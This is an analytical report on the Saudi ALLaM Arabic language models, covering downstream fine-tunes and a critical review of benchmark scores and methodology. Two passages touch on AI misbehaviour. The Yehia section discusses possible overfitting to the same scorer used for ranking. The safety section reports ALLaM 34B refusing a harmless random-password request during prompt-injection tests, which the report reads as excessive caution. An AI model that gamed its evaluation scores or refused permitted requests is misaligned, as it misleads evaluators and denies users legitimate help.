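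These figures don't measure how many people use the model. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, so a server that fetches the model every time it restarts can add dozens of downloads a month, while someone who downloads it once and uses it daily for a year adds only one. The count also leaves out copies from other sites and doesn't distinguish a student's experiment from a company's product.

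One of those other sites is Ollama, which makes it easy to run models on a personal computer. A version that the user iKhalid uploaded there had 2,696 total downloads by May 2026. That is far below a single month's count on Hugging Face, although the two sites may count downloads differently.

### Compressed copies and a reasoning model

Developers soon made versions for ordinary computers. Omartificial-Intelligence-Space's *ALLaM 7B Instruct preview Q8 0 GGUF* gives instructions for running 8-bit and 4-bit copies with llama.cpp, a program for running language models on PCs and Macs. Another 8-bit copy, ar-llm-browser's *ALLaM-7B-w8a16*, has no description and had 39 downloads in a month.

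The developer adeebaldkheel trained ALLaM to write out its working before it answers, and released the result as *ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview-reasoning*. In the sample, the model solves 2x + 3 = 7 by subtracting 3 from both sides and then dividing by 2. The developer warns that the model is still in the research phase and may be unreliable. It had 81 monthly downloads in June 2026, compared with thousands for the original. That figure doesn't include downloads of the 11 compressed versions that mradermacher had made.

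### Yehia and the question of overfitting

Within weeks of the release, the developer group Navid-AI took on a more ambitious project, building a conversational model called Yehia from ALLaM. As of 2 March 2025, Yehia ranked first among models of 0.5 to 25 billion parameters on AraGen, a leaderboard for Arabic models, according to Navid-AI's *Yehia* (2025).

Navid-AI trained it with Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a scoring system rates each one. Training then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. In the standard version, an answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 2, 4, 4 and 6, the last has an advantage of about +1.4, the first about −1.4, and the middle two 0.

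Navid-AI took its scoring system, 3C3H, from AraGen. 3C3H rates answers on qualities such as correctness, completeness and helpfulness. Navid-AI therefore trained Yehia on the same measure that AraGen later used to rank it. In a post announcing the result, Navid-AI's developer raised this problem and asked whether the gain was good for users or "another type of overfitting", meaning that the model had learned to score well on the test. A high rank on a leaderboard with a different scoring system, or a blind comparison by Arabic speakers, would be better evidence of improvement.

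Navid-AI's metadata for Yehia lists ALLaM as the base model but has no licence field. Users have to accept conditions that refer to Navid-AI's licensing and usage policies before downloading the model. Someone building a product on Yehia would therefore need to check both SDAIA's terms for the original weights and Navid-AI's terms for the new version.

### Teaching ALLaM Saudi dialects and poetry

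Barmandah, a researcher at Umm Al-Qura University in Makkah, wanted a model that could write the everyday Arabic of Saudi Arabia. Most Arabic models tend to produce Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and schooling. In *Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM*, Barmandah (2025) trained ALLaM on 5,466 computer-generated examples, half in the Hijazi dialect of western Saudi Arabia and half in the Najdi dialect of the centre.

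The training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the new matrix is W + 2BA, where B and A are thin matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers, but with Barmandah's settings B and A together contain 262,144, or 1.6% as many. Adapting ALLaM this way therefore takes far less memory than full fine-tuning.

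In the better of two versions, each training request began with a dialect tag. A separate program classified 84.2% of the new model's answers as Gulf Arabic, up from 48.0% for the original ALLaM. The program can't reliably distinguish Hijazi from Najdi, so the result is stronger evidence of a move away from formal Arabic than of mastery of either dialect. Only three native speakers rated the model, giving it 68.8% for dialect and 74.8% for fluency.

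Barmandah also reports stronger diversity, and individual answers did use more varied word combinations. But the answers also became more alike, with a similarity score rising from 0.017 to 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model may have learned a set of stock dialect phrases along with the dialect.

Barmandah published the code but kept the dataset and the new weights private. The examples in the dataset came from another provider's AI model, and Barmandah wanted to respect that provider's terms. Other developers can repeat the method with their own examples but can't download the Saudi-dialect model.

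*Instruction-Guided Poetry Generation in Arabic and Its Dialects* (2026) trained models from four families, including ALLaM, to write, continue and restore poems. ALLaM's rhyme score rose from 14.4 to 55.4 for new poems and from 52.0 to 80.1 for continuing a poem, but its score for including requested key phrases fell from 37.3 to 33.1. After training, ALLaM did best of the four families across Modern Standard Arabic and the dialects.

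ManarAlrabie used ALLaM in *arabic-llm-curated-1m* to study whether the quality or the quantity of examples matters more in Arabic instruction tuning. The resulting adapter, a small file of changes to ALLaM's weights, was mainly for research and had only 13 monthly downloads.

The download also makes large tests easier, because researchers can run thousands of questions through the 7B weights automatically and choose their own settings. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, by contrast, had to collect its 115 answers through HUMAIN Chat. In September 2026, *YallaMorph* still included ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview in a test of Arabic word formation, alongside much newer models such as GPT-5.4.

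## How well ALLaM handles Arabic

The 7B ALLaM models were among the stronger small Arabic models of 2024 and 2025, especially on formal Arabic and Saudi school subjects. Their results on independent tests of dialect and culture are more mixed, and newer open models now score higher. Evidence about ALLaM 34B, the model behind HUMAIN Chat, comes mainly from one small study.

### What the main tests measure

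Arabic MMLU has 14,575 multiple-choice questions in 40 subjects, taken from school exams across North Africa, the Levant and the Gulf. The questions were originally written in Arabic, unlike those in the translated versions of MMLU, an older English test. A high score shows broad school knowledge and an ability to read formal Arabic. It is weak evidence of how well the model writes, because the model only has to pick an option.

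ACVA has 8,710 true-or-false questions about Arab culture, so guessing gets about half of them right. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo generated the questions, so the test partly measures agreement with an American model's output about Arab culture. It also barely separates small models from large ones. Bari and colleagues report that the versions of ALLaM built on Llama 2 scored 80.33 at 7B, 78.59 at 13B and 79.01 at 70B, while the models' Arabic MMLU scores rose from 66.9 to 75.92.

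IEN tests models on the Saudi national curriculum from first grade to the end of high school, using questions from the education ministry's online learning platform.

MT-Bench is the only one of the four tests that requires the model to write out its answers. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and another AI model marks the answers out of ten. SDAIA translated the questions by machine, then had people check them and adapt them to Arab culture. An AI judge can mark thousands of answers cheaply, but it may favour a style like its own or miss phrases that would sound odd to a native speaker.

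Bari and colleagues themselves warn that multiple-choice results may not be robust and that MT-Bench has probably leaked into models' training data. A model trained on the questions can score well without being any better at Arabic. *BALSAM*, a project for testing Arabic models, raises the same concern about Arabic tests generally, most of which are fixed and public. It uses test sets that developers can't see.

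### SDAIA's own scores

| Test | ALLaM-1-13b-instruct (May 2024) | ALLaM-2-7b-instruct (September 2024) | ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic MMLU | 68.1 | 69.15 | 67.78 |
| ACVA | 78.6 | 78.2 | 76.33 |
| IEN, multiple choice | – | 90.8 | 91.77 |
| IEN, true or false | – | 85.6 | 82.95 |
| MT-Bench in Arabic (out of 10) | 7.38 | 6.6 | 5.9 |

SDAIA built the 13B ALLaM model by training Llama 2 further, which improved its Arabic considerably. On the watsonx card, SDAIA gives the 13B chat version of Llama 2 a score of 35.8 on Arabic MMLU, about half of ALLaM's.

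The table also suggests that the 13B model is better at conversation than the 7B models, although their knowledge scores are similar. The comparison with the downloadable model is weak, because GPT-4o judged that model and GPT-4 judged the other two. But the downloadable model's own score falls from 6.93 for first answers to 4.88 for follow-ups, so it may struggle to keep a conversation going.

SDAIA also had people compare a 13B ALLaM with other models in 70 two-turn conversations on subjects from Arabic linguistics to health. Three evaluators voted on each pair of answers. ALLaM won more often than it lost against Jais 30B, from the United Arab Emirates, and two models from the Canadian company Cohere. GPT-4 ranked first overall. The 13B model's scores in the paper match those on the watsonx card, after rounding, on the five Arabic knowledge tests that appear in both. Its English MMLU score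 differs (61.8 in the paper, 63.4 on the card). The model in the paper may therefore be the one IBM's customers use or a closely related version.

SDAIA's claim that ALLaM 70B had the best Arabic score on MT-Bench may rest on a labelling mistake. Bari and colleagues report a score of 8.19, just ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo at 8.12. However, for several other models, the watsonx and Azure cards show the paper's Arabic scores as English and its English scores as Arabic. If the cards are right, ALLaM 70B scored 7.44 in Arabic, behind GPT-3.5 Turbo at 7.55.

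### Why GPT-4o has two different scores

On the Azure card, SDAIA reports Arabic MMLU scores of 69.15 for ALLaM-2-7b-instruct and 66.83 for GPT-4o. On the Hugging Face card, HUMAIN reports 67.78 for ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview and 79.02 for GPT-4o. ALLaM's scores differ by about one point between the cards, but GPT-4o's differ by twelve, and the test has too many questions for chance to explain a difference that large. A customer who read only the Azure card could conclude that a 7B Saudi model knew more than OpenAI's leading model of the time.

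The two cards may refer to different versions of GPT-4o, since OpenAI updated the model under the same name. The wording of the prompts may also have changed. SDAIA's scoring method is another possible cause. With an open model, a tester can compare the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D. With a hosted model, the tester often has only the written answer, and according to HUMAIN's card, SDAIA required an exact match. A model that wrote "The correct answer is B" might be marked wrong if the scoring program accepted only "B".

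Some of SDAIA's other results look more like scoring or prompting problems than gaps in knowledge, though they don't prove why GPT-4o scored as it did. On the Azure card, GPT-4o and Claude Opus did better on machine-translated questions than on native Arabic ones, while every other model in the table did better on the native ones. In the 2024 paper, the 70B version of Llama 3 scored 36.27 on Arabic MMLU, far below the 8B version's 53.98.

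Other tests also changed between the cards. On AraMath, a set of about 600 maths problems, ALLaM's score rose from 41.5 to 66.78 and GPT-4o's from 58.83 to 83.47. Two unrelated models are unlikely to both gain about 25 points unless the test or its setup changed. The IEN true-or-false set shrank from 10,910 questions to 5,823. Scores are therefore best compared within one card, and small differences between the columns of the table above mean little.

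### How the Saudi curriculum affects the average

On the Hugging Face card, ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview averages 64.42 over 12 Arabic scores, ahead of 60.55 for Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba. Two of the 12 scores come from IEN. Without them, ALLaM's average is

(12 × 64.42 − 91.77 − 82.95) / 10 = 59.83,

and Qwen's is 58.17. The lead shrinks from 3.9 points to 1.7. Most of the difference comes from the multiple-choice half of IEN, where ALLaM scored 91.77 and Qwen 66.38. ALLaM even beat Qwen2.5-72B on that test, though the larger model won on all 11 of the others.

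SDAIA had good reason to aim for a high IEN score, because Saudi ministries, schools and companies want a model that knows the country's history, institutions and religious teaching as Saudis learn them. But this knowledge is of little use to a publisher in Cairo or a hospital in Casablanca, and curriculum questions in formal Arabic don't test whether a model understands patients who write in Moroccan dialect.

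The training data could also have overlapped with IEN, because SDAIA collected text from Saudi public bodies and IEN comes from a government platform. SDAIA says on the Azure card that only its evaluation team had access to ETEC, another Saudi exam set, to prevent such overlap, but it does not say the same about IEN.

ALLaM's lowest score among the 12 Arabic results on the card is for following instructions. Each prompt in Ar-IFEval contains two to four instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit. ALLaM followed 67.65% of the individual instructions but satisfied every instruction in 31.34% of prompts. A model with a 67.65% chance of following each of three instructions would be expected to follow all three about as often, since 0.6765³ ≈ 0.31. Llama 3.3 70B satisfied every instruction in 70.9% of prompts. Developers whose applications need answers in a strict format have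 good reason to test ALLaM carefully first.

### The study of ALLaM 34B

Omer Nacar of NAMAA Community in Riyadh tested ALLaM 34B through HUMAIN Chat in August 2025. The resulting paper, *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, lists no affiliation with HUMAIN or SDAIA. Nacar entered each of 23 prompts five times, and three AI models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) rated the 115 answers from 1 to 5.

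ALLaM 34B averaged 4.92 for both writing tasks and mixing Arabic with English, 4.74 for formal Arabic, 4.64 for reasoning, 4.54 for safety and 4.21 for dialect. The study is too small to support Nacar's conclusion that the model is ready for real-world use. It has about three prompts per category, and repeating each prompt five times doesn't make up for that. It also has no comparison model, so GPT-5 or a much weaker system might have scored just as well on the same prompts.

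The overall score can also hide bad answers, because it averages in fluency and safety. A harmless answer that gets 5 for both fluency and safety, 2 for accuracy and 3 for following instructions still scores 3.75 overall.

The dialect result of 4.21 is higher than every overall score Nacar reports for individual dialects, so it can't be their average. Those scores are about 3.8 for Najdi, Hijazi and Egyptian, 3.3 for Moroccan and 2.73 for Levantine.

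Nacar's examples are more informative. A question in Najdi about the weather in Riyadh often produced a weather report in English. A question in Hijazi about the news in Jeddah produced a long bulletin in formal Arabic, and the model often answered a friendly Egyptian greeting by introducing itself formally. ALLaM 34B apparently understood the dialects but often didn't answer in them. Yet Nacar reports perfect dialect scores for all three dialects, which is hard to reconcile with these answers. Nacar also says a human check agreed closely with the AI judges, but gives no figures.

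HUMAIN claims on its 2025 web page for the model that an independent benchmark confirms the company's lead in "Arabic LLMs Built in the Arab World". That category excludes GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen, which many Arabic speakers could use instead.

### Two grammar tests that disagree

*AraLingBench* (Zbib, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) tested knowledge of the Arabic language itself. Five linguists at the American University of Beirut wrote 150 new multiple-choice questions, 30 each on spelling, syntax, morphology (how words are formed), grammar and reading comprehension. ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview tied for first among 35 open models with 74.0%. The other four models in the top five were versions of Yehia, which Navid-AI built from ALLaM. The best model outside the top five scored 62.7%.

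This is ALLaM's strongest outside result. With 150 questions, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.74 × 0.26 / 150), or about 7 percentage points, so the lead is probably real. The scores for individual skills are much less certain. ALLaM scored 86.7% on spelling and 60.0% on syntax, but each figure is based on only 30 questions. No model scored higher than 60.0% on syntax.

Zbib and colleagues chose their models from the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. Hugging Face's *The Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard 2* (2025) explains that earlier Arabic rankings often covered one research group's own test or relied on results that developers calculated themselves. ALLaM scored lower than Qatar's Fanar-1-9B on all seven of the leaderboard's tests, though often by only about a point.

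| Test | ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview | Fanar-1-9B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic MMLU | 64.9 | 65.8 | 60.0 |
| MadinahQA (language and grammar) | 54.2 | 73.4 | 35.6 |
| AraTrust (safety) | 86.9 | 88.3 | 86.1 |
| ALRAGE (answering from a given passage) | 76.8 | 77.0 | 78.9 |
| Average of all seven leaderboard tests | 65.2 | 70.3 | 63.2 |
| AraLingBench | 74.0 | 60.0 | 58.7 |

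MadinahQA and AraLingBench both test Arabic grammar, but Fanar leads by 19 points on MadinahQA and ALLaM leads by 14 on AraLingBench. The questions or prompts must differ in a way that strongly affects the scores. Until someone explains the difference, ALLaM's first place on AraLingBench is weak evidence that it handles Arabic grammar better than Fanar.

The leaderboard figures also suggest that SDAIA's tests did not simply favour its own model. On Arabic MMLU, SDAIA reported a score of 69.36 for Qwen2.5-14B and 67.78 for ALLaM, whereas ALLaM scored higher than Qwen2.5-14B in the table from Zbib and colleagues.

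### Dialects

For *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025), Altakrori, Habash and colleagues had native and near-native speakers translate 3,135 questions from an English test into Egyptian, Moroccan, Saudi, Syrian and Emirati Arabic. The researchers work at IBM, which sells access to ALLaM, and at two universities in Abu Dhabi. They tested 19 open models with up to 13 billion parameters.

ALLaM-7B-Instruct averaged 56.0% across the dialects, compared with 60.3% in Modern Standard Arabic and 66.7% in English. It had the fifth-highest dialect average of the 19 models, close behind Fanar-1-9B at 56.2%. The researchers advise against ranking individual models, which is sensible when gaps are this small. Despite its Saudi origins, ALLaM had no advantage in Saudi dialect, scoring 56.2%, compared with 56.6% in Egyptian and 58.2% in Emirati.

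The model was much worse at naming a dialect than at answering questions in it. It recognised 95.4% of the questions in standard Arabic, but only 23.0% of the Saudi ones and 4.0% of the Emirati ones. Guessing would get 16.7%. Most of the other models also did badly. An older program made for the task averaged 52.4% over the five dialects, compared with ALLaM's 29.4%, so a company that wants to sort messages by dialect would probably do better with a program of that kind.

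Telling ALLaM which dialect a question was in lowered its accuracy by two or three points, and the same happened to most of the other models. Developers may therefore get better answers by leaving the label out. (Barmandah's dialect tags are a different case, because that model learned the tags in training.)

Translating dialect questions into English first raised ALLaM's accuracy by only 1.3 points, compared with 27.4 points for Qwen3-4B, a small multilingual model. Developers can prompt ALLaM in Arabic directly and skip the translation step.

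### Culture, poetry and safety

HUMAIN promotes ALLaM 34B as culturally intelligent, and SDAIA's ACVA scores put the 7B models ahead of GPT-4o. But ALLaM-7B-Instruct did poorly in a conversation-based test, *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (May 2026). It scored below 0.5 throughout, while the similarly sized Jais-2-8B and Hala-9B scored about 0.65 or more. Fanar-1-9B also did poorly. ALLaM is evidently better at judging whether a statement about Arab culture is true than at handling culture in a conversation.

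How well ALLaM compares in poetry also depends on the measure. In *Instruction-Guided Poetry Generation in Arabic and Its Dialects*, ALLaM's new poems, before any extra training, were closer in meaning to the reference poems than those of Llama 3 8B (a similarity score of 80.6 against 74.4). But they rhymed less well (14.4 against 22.4) and included fewer of the phrases the user had asked for (37.3 against 61.0).

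The 7B model's safety score of 86.9 on AraTrust is good but not exceptional for its size, since Fanar-1-9B and Hala-9B both scored higher. AraTrust's human-written questions include direct and disguised attacks, as well as harmless requests that contain sensitive words. In Nacar's small test, ALLaM 34B refused attempts to make it ignore its instructions. One of these attempts asked only for a random password, so the refusal may also show excessive caution.

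These results are a poor measure of ALLaM's knowledge of Islam, which matters to many of its intended users. The downloadable model scored 51.58 on the Arabic Exams test, which includes Islamic studies but combines them with physics and other subjects in a single score.

### ALLaM among the models of 2026

SDAIA compared ALLaM with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, which were current at the time but are now several generations old. The closest recent match for the 7B model is Jais-2-8B, which Altakrori and colleagues added to their results after the main experiments. It averaged 55.3% on the dialect questions, compared with 56.0% for ALLaM and 67.2% for the larger Jais-2-70B. ALLaM therefore still performs about as well as newer models of its size on some tests, but a developer with better hardware can now download a much stronger Arabic model.

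Stanford University's HELM project found a similar pattern on the leaderboard's seven tests. *HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025) reports that open models made specifically for Arabic did worse than both closed models and multilingual open ones. The best open model was Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, with an average score of 0.786 out of 1. The paper's written results don't include a separate score for ALLaM.

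*HELM Arabic Enterprise* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2026), a second ranking from May 2026, compared ALLaM with other models on business tasks. The models wrote company news, solved finance problems and answered questions about the law of the United Arab Emirates. The Arabic-specific open models again did worse than the others, and the researchers suggest that the models' age may be the reason. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 0.738, the highest of the open models. The legal questions are a poor test for a Saudi company, which needs a model that knows Saudi law.

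HUMAIN's figures for humain-m3 are consistent with this, but they are hard to compare with ALLaM's. The model's average of 89.37% is far higher than the 65.2 in the table above, though HUMAIN may have used different tests, and SDAIA's own cards show that changing the setup can change a score substantially. A fair comparison would run humain-m3 and ALLaM 34B on the same questions with the same settings.

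Stanford's rankings could provide that comparison, but they are not fully independent. Stanford produced both with Arabic.AI, a UAE-founded company whose model LLM-X came first each time. Wamda's *Arabic.AI secures strategic investment from HUMAIN* (2026) reports that HUMAIN announced an investment in the company on 1 September 2026. Both rankings first appeared before the investment, but any future edition that includes ALLaM would rank a model owned by HUMAIN, an investor in Arabic.AI. Stanford publishes every prompt, answer and score, so outsiders can check the results.
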